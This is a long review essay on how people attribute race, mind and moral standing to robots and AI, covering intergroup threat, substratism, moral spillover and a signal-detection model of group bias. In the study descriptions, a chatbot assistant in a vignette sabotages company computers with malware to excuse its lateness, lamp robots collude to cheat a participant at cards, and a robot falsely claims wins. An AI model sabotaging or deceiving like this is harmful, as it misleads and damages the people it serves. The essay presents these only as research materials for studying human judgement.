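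None of these choices directly measures perceived mind. Participants rated how helpful the robot would be, whether its use concerned them and how much it mattered that it looked human, but not whether it could think or feel. People might prefer light robots as tutors because they consider them more intelligent, which would involve agency. They might also prefer them because they expect parents to be more comfortable with a light robot, or because a light robot matches the tutors they have known.

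### Whether a robot can have a race

Sparrow (2019) argues in *Robotics has a race problem* that some robots have a race, whereas researchers who call a robot "Black" or "White" usually mean that people see it that way. He starts from social constructionism about race, the view that members of a race share no biological essence and have in common only that people treat them as members. On this view, race exists wherever people recognize it, so a robot is Black if people recognize it as Black and respond to it accordingly.

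Sparrow anticipates the objection that only humans can have a race. He agrees that a robot without feelings has no experience of racism and no life history shaped by it. But people talk about a robot's legs or head even though these are metal and plastic, and he thinks "race" is no more metaphorical than "leg". He also argues that a robot's race can have real effects, because a robot that learns from its interactions could behave differently depending on whether people treat it as Black or White.

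For Sparrow, a robot has a race when most people who meet it respond to it in racial terms, with a good deal of agreement about which race it is. This can be true even if some people see no race in the robot or its designers never thought about race. Two people can disagree about whether a third is White or Asian without concluding that the third person has no race.

By that standard, the evidence from Addison and colleagues is mixed, because most of their participants assigned the robots a race but fewer than half called the Black robot Black. They agreed more about the White robot's race, but that robot was the colour of light human skin, so the result doesn't establish that people see ordinary white plastic robots as White.

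Sparrow's own definition of race creates a further difficulty for the claim that robots have one. In *Do robots have race?*, he writes that to have a race is to be recognized as a member of a racial group and to recognize oneself as one. People might recognize today's robots as members of a racial group, but the robots don't recognize themselves that way. Sparrow suggests that sophisticated robots may one day affirm a racial identity, which implies that present ones don't. Someone who accepts social constructionism could therefore say that people treat robots as if they had a race without agreeing that robots have one.

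Critics also object to how widely people apply the idea. Obadia told Scientific American that racism is "much more a human problem rather than a robotic one". Sparrow agrees with Bartneck about washing machines, saying that people don't usually attribute race to appliances or animals and that some robots will have no race either. He and Obadia disagree mostly about how often people see race in humanoid robots outside American experiments. More evidence could settle that.

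Even scholars of the subject can disagree about a particular robot. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is mostly white with a black head and black panels. The digital ethics expert Davi Ottenheimer saw blackface and the fantasy of a controllable Black servant in Tesla's 2021 presentation of the concept. Sparrow reads the robot as White. Obadia thinks that too much emphasis on race distorts how people see a robot's colour.

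### Sparrow's dilemma for designers

Sparrow thinks that if robots have a race, designers face a problem whichever colour they choose. Of the 125 humanoid robots he counted, between 66% and 72% were white enough that people would probably see them as White. He thinks a world full of White robots would leave out most of humanity and invite accusations of racism. But robots exist to serve people, so making them Black or Brown risks presenting people of those races as servants or slaves. He gives the example of Rastus, a robot with black rubber skin that the American company Westinghouse built in 1930 as a caricature of a Black servant.

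The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, or forced labour. Sparrow draws on the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, who argues that fictional debates about whether robots could be sentient closely parallel historical debates about whether Africans had souls. This is where Sparrow's argument connects most closely to mind attribution, because in both debates, deciding that a group had no inner life made it easier to justify using its members as labour. However, this similarity doesn't show that people today see less mind in a robot because they associate it with a race.

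Sparrow proposes designing robots that people won't assign a race to. Monash University's *Does robotics have a race problem?* quotes him suggesting that this may mean making them blue, or not humanoid at all. Silver and teal were popular in He and colleagues' studies, which suggests that users would accept such robots and might even prefer them. But choosing a teal robot doesn't prove that people see no race in it. Sparrow warns that people might see silver robots as White, or any non-white robot in a service job as Black or Brown.

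The table compares the studies of ratings, comments and choices. Only Eyssel and Loughnan measured perceived mind directly.

| Study | What researchers measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyssel and Loughnan | Agency and experience | 61 White Americans | No significant overall effect of the robot's apparent race, but an interaction with the rater's prejudice |
| Ogunyale and colleagues | Recognition and intensity of a robot's emotions | 198 people online | No significant difference between black and white robots |
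| Strait and colleagues | Dehumanizing comments | 328 YouTube comments on three robots | 42% for the Black robot, 36% for the Asian one, 18% for the White one |
| Banks and Koban | Stereotypes about race and sex | People judging one humanoid robot | "Scant influence" of skin tone or gendered traits |
| Obadia's fieldwork, as reported by Scientific American | Behaviour around real robots | People in Europe and Asia | Race not a significant factor |
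| He and colleagues, scenes without workers | Choice of robot for a job | 421 Americans | About half chose silver or teal; light robots preferred for hospital and tutoring, dark ones for construction and sports |
| He and colleagues, scenes with workers | Choice of a robot matching the worker's race | 617 Americans | Odds of a match 5.93 times as high when the worker fitted a stereotype; no effect of the participant's own race |

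## Studies that set humans as one group against machines as another

Banks and Koban's participants seemed to stereotype a humanoid robot as a robot, whatever its skin tone. If people generally do this, the most important group boundary is between humans and machines, and every robot belongs to an outgroup, even one with a German name or a place on the participant's team. Some people already talk about machines as an outgroup. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) mentions that "clankers", a slur for robots and AI systems, is popular online.

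### Threats to jobs and threats to human distinctiveness

Intergroup threat theory explains bad relations between groups by what each group fears from the other. A realistic threat is a threat to a group's money, other resources, physical safety or survival. An identity threat, also called a symbolic threat, arises when another group challenges a group's values, beliefs or distinctiveness. In 2019 the psychologists Eric Vanman and Arvid Kappas applied the theory to social robots, reasoning that the same principles govern how people treat robots and human outgroups.

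Researchers measure realistic threat by asking people whether robots are causing job losses, and identity threat by asking whether robot technology is challenging "the very essence of what it means to be human".

A machine can pose a realistic threat without seeming to have much of a mind, as when a welding arm takes someone's job. Identity threat should depend more on perceived mind, because a machine that seems to think, feel or look human has something that people may regard as uniquely human.

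*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) reviews experiments on both kinds of threat. Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016) found that people felt a realistic threat from robots that outperformed humans on physical and mental tasks. Złotowski and colleagues (2017) found that autonomous robots threatened people's sense of human uniqueness and of safety. Participants who read about autonomous robots also became more negative about robots in general and more willing to halt robotics research. Ferrari and colleagues (2016), among others, linked humanlike robot design to threatened human uniqueness.

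An autonomous humanlike robot combines several qualities, so it's hard to know which of them people fear. Pauketat and colleagues separated autonomy from sentience in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, who read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient led people to see more mind in it than describing it as autonomous did. Autonomy increased the threat people felt from AI more than sentience did, and sentience affected threat inconsistently.

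People seem mainly to fear a machine's ability to act on its own, which is closer to agency than to experience. If they simply felt more threatened the more mind they saw, the sentient AI should have frightened them more than the autonomous one. Participants inferred autonomy from sentience more than the reverse, so those who read about a sentient AI had some reason to feel threatened, but they did not reliably do so. Feeling may matter more in combination with thinking, since an earlier study that Pauketat and colleagues cite found that an AI with both cognitive and emotional capacities scared people more than an AI with only one.

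Both descriptions made people more willing to give AI in general moral consideration, even though the autonomous description also made AI seem more dangerous.

### Whether threat makes people deny mind

Pauketat and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a description to read, so the differences in felt threat must come from the descriptions. In these experiments, people's beliefs about an AI's capacities affected how threatened they felt.

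People who feel that machines are encroaching on what makes humans special might protect that specialness by insisting that machines can't really feel. Pauketat and colleagues describe an "AI effect", in which people try harder to distinguish humans from advanced AI systems that share human attributes. Giger and colleagues (2019) report that people who believe in human uniqueness are more likely to deny that AI has emotions. This correlation fits defensive denial, but someone might also believe in human uniqueness because they have concluded that nothing else has emotions like ours.

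Pauketat and Anthis's own survey does not support the theory that people who feel threatened by machines see less mind in them. Americans who saw more identity threat in robots and AI attributed slightly more mind to future AI systems, with a standardized coefficient of .13. (These coefficients usually fall between −1 and 1, and 0 means no relationship.) This isn't good evidence of a positive link, because the result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and answers to the three identity-threat questions were not very consistent with one another. Still, the theory predicts a negative coefficient, and the positive one resembles Hackel and colleagues' finding that partisans who felt threatened saw minds in their opponents more readily.

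Researchers could test whether feeling threatened leads people to deny that robots have minds. Half of the participants would read that AI systems are overtaking people at something they value, such as writing music, and the other half would read something neutral. Everyone would then rate the same robot's agency and experience separately, in case threat raises one and lowers the other.

### One AI's wrongdoing and the reputation of all AI

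When people see an outgroup as uniform, they may hold every member responsible for what one does. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether this happens with AI in two preregistered online experiments. They call the effect moral spillover, meaning that a moral judgement of one individual carries over to others.

In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant with a deadline, described to some as a chatbot and to others as a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work, and managers scolded many of them. In the other version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and everyone carried on as usual.

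Participants then rated how likely the assistant and its whole group (chatbot assistants or human personal assistants) were to do immoral things, such as breaking the law against orders, and moral things, such as saving someone at their own risk. They also rated how much moral concern each deserved, for example whether it should be treated with respect.

The second experiment, with 684 Americans, used the same story, but the assistant now had a name, Ezal, which pilot participants had placed about midway between humanlike and machinelike. The groups were now all AIs and all humans, and every participant rated both.

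| Group that participants rated, 1 to 7 | Likely to act immorally, after the neutral story | Likely to act immorally, after the sabotage | Deserves moral concern, after the neutral story | Deserves moral concern, after the sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 5.89 | 5.53 |
| All AIs (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 4.28 | 3.65 |
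| All humans (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 6.59 | 6.34 |

In the first experiment, one bad assistant damaged its group's reputation about equally whether it was a chatbot or a human. In the second, sabotage by an AI raised the expected immorality of AIs in general by more than a point, while sabotage by a human barely changed the ratings of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

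The averages for moral behaviour are less reliable. In the first experiment, the two neutral-story averages appear to have been swapped in print, because the paper's overall averages come out right only when they are switched back. As printed, chatbot assistants lost about four times as much as human assistants. With the two averages switched, the losses are similar (0.55 for chatbots and 0.65 for humans), which agrees with the researchers' conclusion. In the second experiment, the printed loss for all AIs is 0.22, which is too small for the reported significance level given the published standard errors.

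One human's wrongdoing also lowered the moral concern that participants thought humans deserve, by about 0.25 points, compared with 0.63 for AI. Manoli and colleagues report the fall for humans as not significant (p = .47), but their test pooled the spread of all the ratings, and people disagreed much more about AIs than about humans. Comparing only the two human averages, using their published standard errors, gives a t of about 3.5, which is clearly significant.

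Despite the "double standard", participants did not end up expecting more immoral behaviour from AIs than from humans. Even those who had read about an AI's sabotage expected less wrongdoing from AIs in general (3.61) than people who had read the harmless story about a human expected from humans (4.05). People already know that humans can be dishonest, but a story about one dishonest AI assistant may tell them something new about AIs.

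Manoli and colleagues suggest outgroup homogeneity as the explanation, meaning that if all AIs seem alike, the conduct of one seems to reveal more about the rest. However, they didn't measure how alike participants thought AIs were. The best support for their explanation comes from an earlier series of thirteen experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An algorithm's mistake changed people's opinion of other algorithms more than a person's mistake changed their opinion of other people, and participants saw algorithms as the more uniform group.

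People could see AIs as uniform without any group bias, though. Most people know hundreds of humans and only a few AI systems, so one new example should change their opinion of AI more than one new person changes their opinion of humans. AI systems can also actually be alike, since many products run on the same underlying model and may share its faults. Someone who trusts all chatbots less after one misbehaves might be inferring a shared fault, as a driver might about other cars of the same model after a recall.

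A comparison with a human outgroup would better distinguish these explanations. American participants could read about sabotage by an American, by a person from a country they know little about, or by an AI, and then rate each group. If the foreigner's sabotage affected ratings of their group as much as the AI's affected ratings of AIs, unfamiliarity or outgroup status would explain the result, rather than anything specific to machines. It is also hard to say why humans were protected only in Manoli and colleagues' second experiment, because it differed from the first in three ways. The researchers acknowledge that the name, the broader group and the double set of ratings could each have contributed.

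Participants in Manoli and colleagues' experiments blamed the AI a little less than the human for the same act, but they blamed the AI's group a good deal more. They rated the guilty human assistant as more immoral than the guilty chatbot in both the first experiment (5.30 against 4.53) and the second (5.58 against 5.17). Manoli and colleagues write that participants in the first experiment judged the chatbot more harshly, but their averages show the reverse.

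None of these ratings measures mind attribution. A person can expect an AI to do harm without thinking it understands what it is doing, just as they can expect harm from a faulty car. The story also gave the chatbot a motive for sabotaging the computers, which was to excuse its own lateness. The researchers excluded about 18% of the people they recruited, many for misidentifying the kind of assistant they had read about. Manoli and colleagues think some may have found it hard to accept an AI described so much like a person.

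### Two robots that seemed to conspire

In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) studied generalization in person. Each of their 48 participants sat at a table with two robots that looked like desk lamps and tried to find the ace among three shuffled cards, playing for chocolate coins. One robot, the "Dealer", appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. The other, the "Advisor", pressed a button to recommend a card.

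The Advisor was right for the first nine rounds. In the tenth, which was double or nothing, it gave half of the participants a wrong answer and the other half a right one. Those given the wrong answer lost everything they had won, and the two robots turned towards each other and bounced in celebration.

Participants who lost this way had more negative attitudes to robots in general on all three parts of a standard questionnaire, and two of the differences were large (t(46) = 3.7 and 3.6). Some of the evidence that participants saw the robots as partners is weaker. The published p-value for how close together they placed the two robots on a diagram is .05, but a standard two-sided test gives about .06. The interviews are more convincing, because 16 of the 24 participants in this group said that the Advisor had worked with the Dealer to deceive them, and one said it had "back-stabbed" her.

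These participants had just lost a game, while those in the other group had just won one, so disappointment may explain some of the difference. The experiment had no version in which the Advisor simply made a mistake and the robots didn't celebrate. It also had no human advisor, so it can't show that people generalize more readily from a robot than from a person. Heimann Saadon and colleagues add that the effect may have faded once participants calmed down.

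The interviews are more relevant to mind perception than the attitude scores. Most people who felt cheated talked about the robots' intentions and described the two robot lamps as planning together, while nobody whose Advisor stayed honest talked about intentions. Short and colleagues had found something similar with a humanoid robot that sometimes claimed to have won rock-paper-scissors games it had lost. Participants attributed greater mental abilities to it than to a version that played fairly. A machine can therefore lose people's goodwill while seeming more capable of planning.

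### Social dominance and bias against artificial beings

If people treat machines as an outgroup, those who are generally hard on outgroups should be hard on machines too. People who score high on measures of social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups dominate others, tend to be more racist and more hostile to immigrants.

Pauketat and Anthis included this measure in a survey of 300 Americans and analysed the responses of 283. They also measured substratism, which they define as prejudice against AIs for being made of silicon rather than biological material. Participants rated how far current and future AIs can think and feel on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 36 for current AIs and 55 for future ones.

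Social dominance did not significantly predict how much mind people expected future AIs to have (coefficient −.10) or their exclusion of AIs from considerations of fairness (.02). Substratism was among the strongest predictors of both, with coefficients of −.30 for future minds and .48 for exclusion. Social dominance and substratism were only weakly correlated (.16). Realistic threat did not significantly predict either outcome, although the theory suggests it would reduce concern for AI.

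The researchers tested social dominance before they added substratism to the analysis, so controlling for substratism could not have reduced the effect of social dominance. But they had already controlled for political views, which may have reduced it somewhat. The sample was also mostly liberal and averaged only 2.26 out of 7 on social dominance. A survey with more people who favour hierarchy might find a stronger link.

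In *Substratism*, Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-item scale of substratism in five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. People who scored high on it felt more threatened by AI, but their scores had little or no relationship with other prejudices. By contrast, Caviola and colleagues (2018) found that speciesism, or giving animals less moral weight because of their species, correlates with racism, sexism, homophobia and social dominance.

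So the bias against machines is probably not ordinary outgroup prejudice. It also doesn't simply favour humans over everything else. In Ladak and colleagues' studies, people with more substratism favoured animals as well as humans over AIs when they had to choose whom to help. *Word: substratism*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes a summary of the results that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had discussed. According to that summary, participants would rather save one biological person than roughly a thousand digital people, and they made the same choice when the victims were pigs. Loyalty to humans might explain the first choice, but it can't explain the second, so any ingroup involved would have to include pigs.

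These results are correlations, and the strongest is partly built into the questions. One item on the scale in the 2022 survey read "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Someone who agrees with that and then denies that fairness applies to artificial beings has given nearly the same answer twice. The link with perceived mind is more informative, but the cause could run either way. Someone might refuse to see a mind in silicon because they are biased against it, or they might have concluded that silicon can't feel and then, consistently, given it less moral weight. Calling the second person prejudiced assumes an answer to whether machines can feel.

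The dilemmas with digital humans and pigs come closer to isolating the effect of material, since the digital version is supposed to be the same in other respects, but participants may not have believed that it was. Researchers could ask people how much pain the digital pig feels and check whether those who say "as much as the real one" still choose the real one.

### Robots as an outgroup that all humans share

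Social psychologists have found that people are kinder to outsiders when they come to see them as fellow members of a larger group. In 2020 Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray argued that robots could lead humans to see one another this way. Next to a machine, people of different races or religions have something obvious in common, and their differences might seem smaller. The three researchers also reported experiments in which reminding people of the growing robot workforce reduced their prejudice against other groups of humans.

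This argument relies on the contrast between humans and machines, which may have more than one effect. Manoli and colleagues suggested that one bad human did little damage to humanity's reputation because rating humans and AIs side by side made each human seem more unique. Jackson, Castelo and Gray's argument requires the contrast to make humans seem more alike. Both could be true, because people could feel a stronger bond with humans in general while noticing how varied they are. But nobody has yet measured both effects in the same participants.

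Robots can serve as a common outgroup only if nearly everyone sees them as outsiders, and people can disagree about whether a robot is one of "us". Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2021) asked about this as "identity closeness" in *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*. In one of their studies, 803 Americans each rated pictures of up to five robots, from a collection of 165, on a scale from 1 ("not at all like me") to 9 ("exactly like me"). A middling average may mean that everyone feels lukewarm about a design, or that some people feel close to the robot while others find it alien, in which case it can't unite them against it. After exclusions, each robot had only about 19 ratings, so it would take a larger sample to tell which people fall on which side.

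Pauketat and Anthis found a clearer split in attitudes to AI as a whole. When they grouped their 283 participants by similarity, 63 felt warmly towards AIs, saw more mind in them and supported rights for them. Another 110 took the opposite view on each point, and 110 fell in between. The researchers point out that the three groups lie along a gradient, so they are not hostile camps. Participants aged 18 to 25 expected future AIs to have more mind (an average of 60 out of 100) than those aged 58 to 76 did (46), although the older group had only 22 people.

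Not everyone shares the fear that is supposed to unite humans against machines. Pauketat and colleagues cite surveys in which 48% of American adults agreed in 2023 that AI is likely to cause human extinction, which leaves about half without this particular reason to unite. That fear also concerns a future danger. When people faced an immediate rival in Fraune's noise-blast game, they sided with their own robots against human opponents.

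Some researchers expect AI to create new divisions between people. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) warn of conflict between those who support AI rights and those who oppose them. *AI rights will divide us*, an essay on the likely response to sentient AI, predicts a long period of confusion and disagreement, because people are very unlikely to change their minds all at once. On this view, people would argue over machines' status rather than unite against them as a common enemy.

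Robots could both unite and divide people, depending on what people are thinking about. A factory worker who hears that machines will replace the whole shift has a reason to feel closer to colleagues of another race. The same worker might fall out with a daughter who believes her chatbot companion can suffer. Jackson, Castelo and Gray wrote about robots as workers, which raises the question of whose job is at risk. Companions raise the question of whether the machine is conscious, the question about machine minds on which people disagree most.

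## The claim that group loyalty will decide which AI systems are thought to have minds

If people see more mind in a robot called Armin than in the same robot called Arman, they might one day believe that the AI systems on their own side have minds and that the others don't, whatever the systems are really like. On this view, group loyalty will decide which machines people think can feel. That goes well beyond the results of the German experiments, and the argument for it has four premises:

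1. Group cues, such as a name, a nationality or a team, change how much mind people see in machines that are otherwise identical.
2. Group cues affect people's judgements more than evidence about how a machine works.
3. Group cues have this effect outside the laboratory, and on AI systems that have no body.
4. Nothing corrects the bias. Expert knowledge, contact with the machines, and institutions such as courts and regulators all leave it in place.

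The argument depends on all four. If expert knowledge reliably corrected people's judgements, for example, it wouldn't matter much how easily a label could mislead them at first.

### Small effects and undecided people

The German experiments show that group cues can raise the mind ratings of an identical robot, but the effect is not large or reliable. MAIK's mind ratings in the card game were only slightly higher than MALIK's, and neither being on a robot's team nor sharing its apparent race raised mind ratings overall.

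A small effect can still change the judgment of someone who is undecided. A label that moves the threshold for seeing a mind in a face by four percentage points matters only for faces near that threshold, not for one that obviously belongs to a doll. The effect of group cues on how people judge AI therefore depends on how close they already are to seeing a mind in it.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, report a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues. They asked when it would first be more than 50% likely that an AI system had each of eight mental capacities. Among the public, 5% thought that AI already had emotions, 6% that it could already feel pleasure or pain, 18% that it already had subjective experience (defined as having experiences that feel like something), and 59% that it already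 had intelligence.

In the card game, the label shifted ratings by about 0.15 standard deviations. If a label shifted everyone's judgement of an AI system by that much, and those judgements were normally distributed, the share of people who saw a mind in the system would rise from 5% to about 7%, or from 50% to 56%. A group label would therefore have had little influence in 2024 on whether people thought a machine could feel, and more on whether they thought it was intelligent. It could have more influence on both if people become less sure that machines can't feel.

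### How weak evidence lets loyalty dominate

The German researchers varied only the label, so their results can't establish whether the label matters more than evidence about how the machine works. That depends on how good the evidence is, which a simple example with invented numbers can illustrate. The example uses signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to yes-or-no judgements made on uncertain evidence.

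Suppose there are many AI systems, and half of them have minds. An observer gives each one a score based on evidence such as how it talks and what engineers report about its design. The scores of systems without minds follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of systems with minds follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a higher average, d. The observer says that a system has a mind if its score is above a cut-off.

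The evidence separates the two kinds of system well when d is large and hardly at all when d is close to zero. An unbiased observer makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off of d/2, halfway between the two averages. Suppose group loyalty lowers the cut-off to d/2 − 0.2 for systems from the observer's own group and raises it to d/2 + 0.2 for all others. The bias is then the 0.4 gap between the two cut-offs.

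When d is 1, the cut-offs are 0.3 and 0.7. A system with a mind scores 1 on average, so it scores above 0.3 about 76% of the time and above 0.7 about 62% of the time. The table shows how often the observer says that a system has a mind.

| Quality of the evidence | System | Own group | Other group | Effect of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (d = 1) | Has a mind | 76% | 62% | 14 points |
| Good (d = 1) | Has no mind | 38% | 24% | 14 points |
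| Good (d = 1) | Effect of evidence | 38 points | 38 points | |
| Poor (d = 0.2) | Has a mind | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
| Poor (d = 0.2) | Has no mind | 54% | 38% | 16 points |
| Poor (d = 0.2) | Effect of evidence | 8 points | 8 points | |

The observer is equally biased whether the evidence is good or poor. With good evidence, the observer sees a mind 38 percentage points more often in systems that have one than in systems that don't, and 14 points more often in systems from their own group than in outsiders. With poor evidence, these differences are 8 and 16 points, so the observer sees a mind more often in a mindless system from their own group (54%) than in an outsider that has one (46%).

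Group and evidence have equal effects when d equals the gap between the cut-offs, which is 0.4 here. Group loyalty therefore has the larger effect only when d is smaller than that gap. If the gap were 0.15, about the size of the card-game effect, evidence would still have the larger effect at d = 0.2, about 8 points compared with 6. That comparison is rough, because the card-game figure reflects variation between people's ratings, while the model describes noise in the evidence.

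The evidence about AI minds is probably poor. In *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Strickland interviewed Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who studies sentience. Birch said that if a mouse behaves as though it feels pain, the best explanation is usually that it does. A large language model may have learned from its training data everything it needs to persuade people that it feels, so its behaviour is much weaker evidence. In terms of the example, a chatbot with feelings and one without could talk in much the same way, so d would be small for anyone who judges by conversation.

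Birch suggests looking at what happens inside AI systems. He was one of 19 researchers who checked whether AI systems had the computational features described by theories of human consciousness. According to one of these, global workspace theory, a mental content becomes conscious when it enters a central workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. The group concluded that the AI systems of the time did not meet the theory's conditions, but Birch stressed how uncertain everyone is about the systems' inner workings. Better tests of this kind would raise d for the researchers who run them, but other people would benefit only if they trusted those researchers.

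People who ignore the best evidence about AI minds may do so for reasons other than group loyalty. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. For every task on the list, most AI researchers disagreed. A member of the public who uses a skilful AI therapist may therefore conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it has feelings, whichever country or company it comes from.

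### Errors in both directions

With poor evidence, the observer in the example sees a mind in 54% of the mindless systems from their own group (false positives) and misses the mind in 38% of the systems that have one (false negatives). For systems from the other group, the false positive rate is 38% and the false negative rate is 54%.

The bias barely increases the total number of mistakes. With poor evidence, an unbiased observer would be wrong 46.0% of the time and a biased one 46.1%. With good evidence, the figures are 30.9% and 31.2%. A researcher who checked only how often people were right could miss the bias, because it mainly affects which mistakes people make about which systems.

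*Conscious AI and Public Perception* describes four possible futures, depending on whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes that it is. In two of them society is mistaken, either believing in AI consciousness that doesn't exist or failing to recognize consciousness that does. This division works only if each question has one yes-or-no answer for all AI. But group loyalty could lead a society to make both mistakes at once. For example, a family might mourn an AI companion that has no mind while a nearby company mistreats a foreign system that can suffer.

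The balance between the two mistakes also depends on how many systems have minds. If only 10 out of 1,000 do, an observer with the same cut-offs and poor evidence would see minds in about 534 mindless systems from their own group and miss about 4 real ones. A sensible observer who knew minds were this rare would require more evidence before attributing one to any system. If current AI has no feelings, group loyalty can produce only false positives.

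### Online descriptions, real robots and AI without a body

In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) tested whether changes that raise mind ratings online also raise them in person. They varied how they described a NAO robot and how it behaved but did not use group labels, so their results apply to group cues only by analogy.

In the first experiment, 77 people online saw a picture of the robot NAO with a description that suggested it had either a lot of mind or very little. The two descriptions were meant to convey the same facts. People who read the high-mind version rated the robot's mind 0.76 standard deviations higher.

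In the second, 62 people watched videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between poles. In one version the robot waved, nodded, said "we" and claimed to enjoy the game. In the other it spoke in the third person and looked only at the puzzle. The more sociable version received higher mind ratings (2.39 against 1.79 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations).

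The third experiment tested the description and the robot's behaviour together. At Uppsala University in Sweden, 99 students read one of the descriptions, played the puzzle with a real NAO robot that was either sociable or not, and then rated its mind. Neither the description nor the behaviour had a significant effect. The average rating was 2.50 after the high-mind description and 2.31 after the low-mind one, and it was the same for both kinds of behaviour.

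Wallkötter and colleagues suggested that a real encounter gives people many sources of information, so each one matters less. If so, a group label should matter less to people who deal with a robot directly. The Stockholm experiments on nationality fit this explanation, since stereotypes faded once people had interacted with the robot.

However, the effect may have shrunk in person rather than disappeared. The description made a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations in person. With about 50 students for each description, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.56 or more. When the researchers combined their data, they found no significant difference between the online and in-person effects (p = .069 for the description and .107 for the behaviour).

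The participants differed too. The researchers thought that age, gender and technical background couldn't explain the result, because none correlated with mind ratings in the third experiment. But those participants were students with an average age of 24, so their ratings are weak evidence of how online workers from several countries would have responded. The online sample for the second experiment was also unusual, because 170 of the 232 people who completed the survey failed an attention check.

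Wallkötter and colleagues mentioned group feeling as one of the extra influences that meeting a robot in person might add, since someone who only watches a video has no team to share with the robot. The Uppsala students played the puzzle alongside NAO, but the researchers did not measure whether the students saw the robot as part of their group.

People may also respond differently to AI with no body. A chatbot has no skin tone and can't wear a flag, so people would assign it to a group based on its maker, its language or the political views they detect in its answers. In the 1996 experiment by Nass and colleagues, people accepted a desktop computer as a teammate, but the results concerned cooperation and perceived similarity rather than mind. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day also has far more information to judge it by than someone who looks at a picture of Armin. Much of that information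 will be the kind of talk that Birch thinks can't be trusted, so a long conversation could weaken the group label's influence without making the person's judgement more accurate.

In a direct test, American and Chinese users would use the same chatbot, but half of each group would be told that an American company made it and half that a Chinese company did. If after a month both groups saw more feeling in the chatbot when they believed it came from their own country, the German results would apply to the kind of AI most people now use.

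Americans show some group bias when they compare AI with people. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, Democrats were much more likely to say that AI was smarter than Republicans than to say it was smarter than Democrats, and Republicans showed the reverse pattern. YouGov found that people were harsher about the other party's intelligence than they were generous about their own party's. Because the questions changed the human group but not the AI, the poll shows loyalty affecting how much intelligence people see in their opponents, not in the AI.

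### Whether expertise and contact correct the bias

Group loyalty would have less influence if experts agreed about which AI systems had minds and other people listened to them. Dreksler and colleagues' survey allows a comparison between AI researchers and the public.

| Question | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 (median) | 1% | 5% |
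| Chance by 2034 (median) | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 (median) | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that AI never will (median) | 10% | 25% |
| Think AI will never feel states such as pleasure or pain | 21% | 47% |
| Think AI will never have emotions | 26% | 52% |
| Agree that developers should never build AI with subjective experience | 17% | 41% |

AI researchers and the public did not differ significantly in their forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience. The researchers were less likely to rule it out forever, and much less likely to rule out pleasure, pain and emotions. Their estimates for 2100 varied almost as much as the public's, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points compared with 36. Expertise in AI therefore doesn't lead people to agree about future systems.

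AI researchers are not specialists in consciousness, and only 6.2% of those invited took part. The invitation didn't mention consciousness, which makes it less likely that the replies came mainly from people with strong views on it. Philosophers showed a similar pattern in a 2020 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite. In that survey, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, but for future systems 39% accepted or leaned towards it and 27% rejected or leaned against it. Experts broadly agreed about the systems of the time, and the public's median of 5% was not far from their view.

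Lucius Caviola, one of Dreksler's co-authors, also surveyed 67 specialists in fields such as digital minds research, AI policy and philosophy, with Brad Saad. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola reports that they gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create them. He thought most people would find those figures even more surprising than he did. But the specialists gave a 65% chance that digital minds would exist by 2100, close to the 60% chance of subjective experience in AI by that date given by the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, though the questions differed.

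Agreement among experts helps only if people trust them. The public and the AI researchers both gave the most weight to technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers. But members of the public further to the right gave less importance to the views of neuroscientists, moral philosophers and philosophers of mind. If these experts announce that an AI system can suffer, the right may give the announcement less weight than the left. Dreksler and colleagues present the link with political views as an exploratory result, from many tests that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

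Contact with AI doesn't clearly bring people closer to agreement. Among AI researchers who forecast when subjective experience in AI would become 50% likely, the median was 2043 for those who used generative AI more than once a day, 2050 for weekly users, and 2088 for the 27 who had tried it once or twice and stopped. AI use did not predict the public's forecasts, but people who used AI more often were more likely to think that an AI system with subjective experience deserved respect, care and legal protection from harm.

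These are correlations, so heavy use may make people more sympathetic to AI, or sympathetic people may use it more. Contact may weaken the effect of a national label, as it did in Stockholm, while strengthening a person's attachment to the system they use. Someone who sees a mind in their own chatbot but not in their neighbour's is biased by a relationship rather than by loyalty to a group.

### Loyalty to a machine's group and loyalty to a human camp

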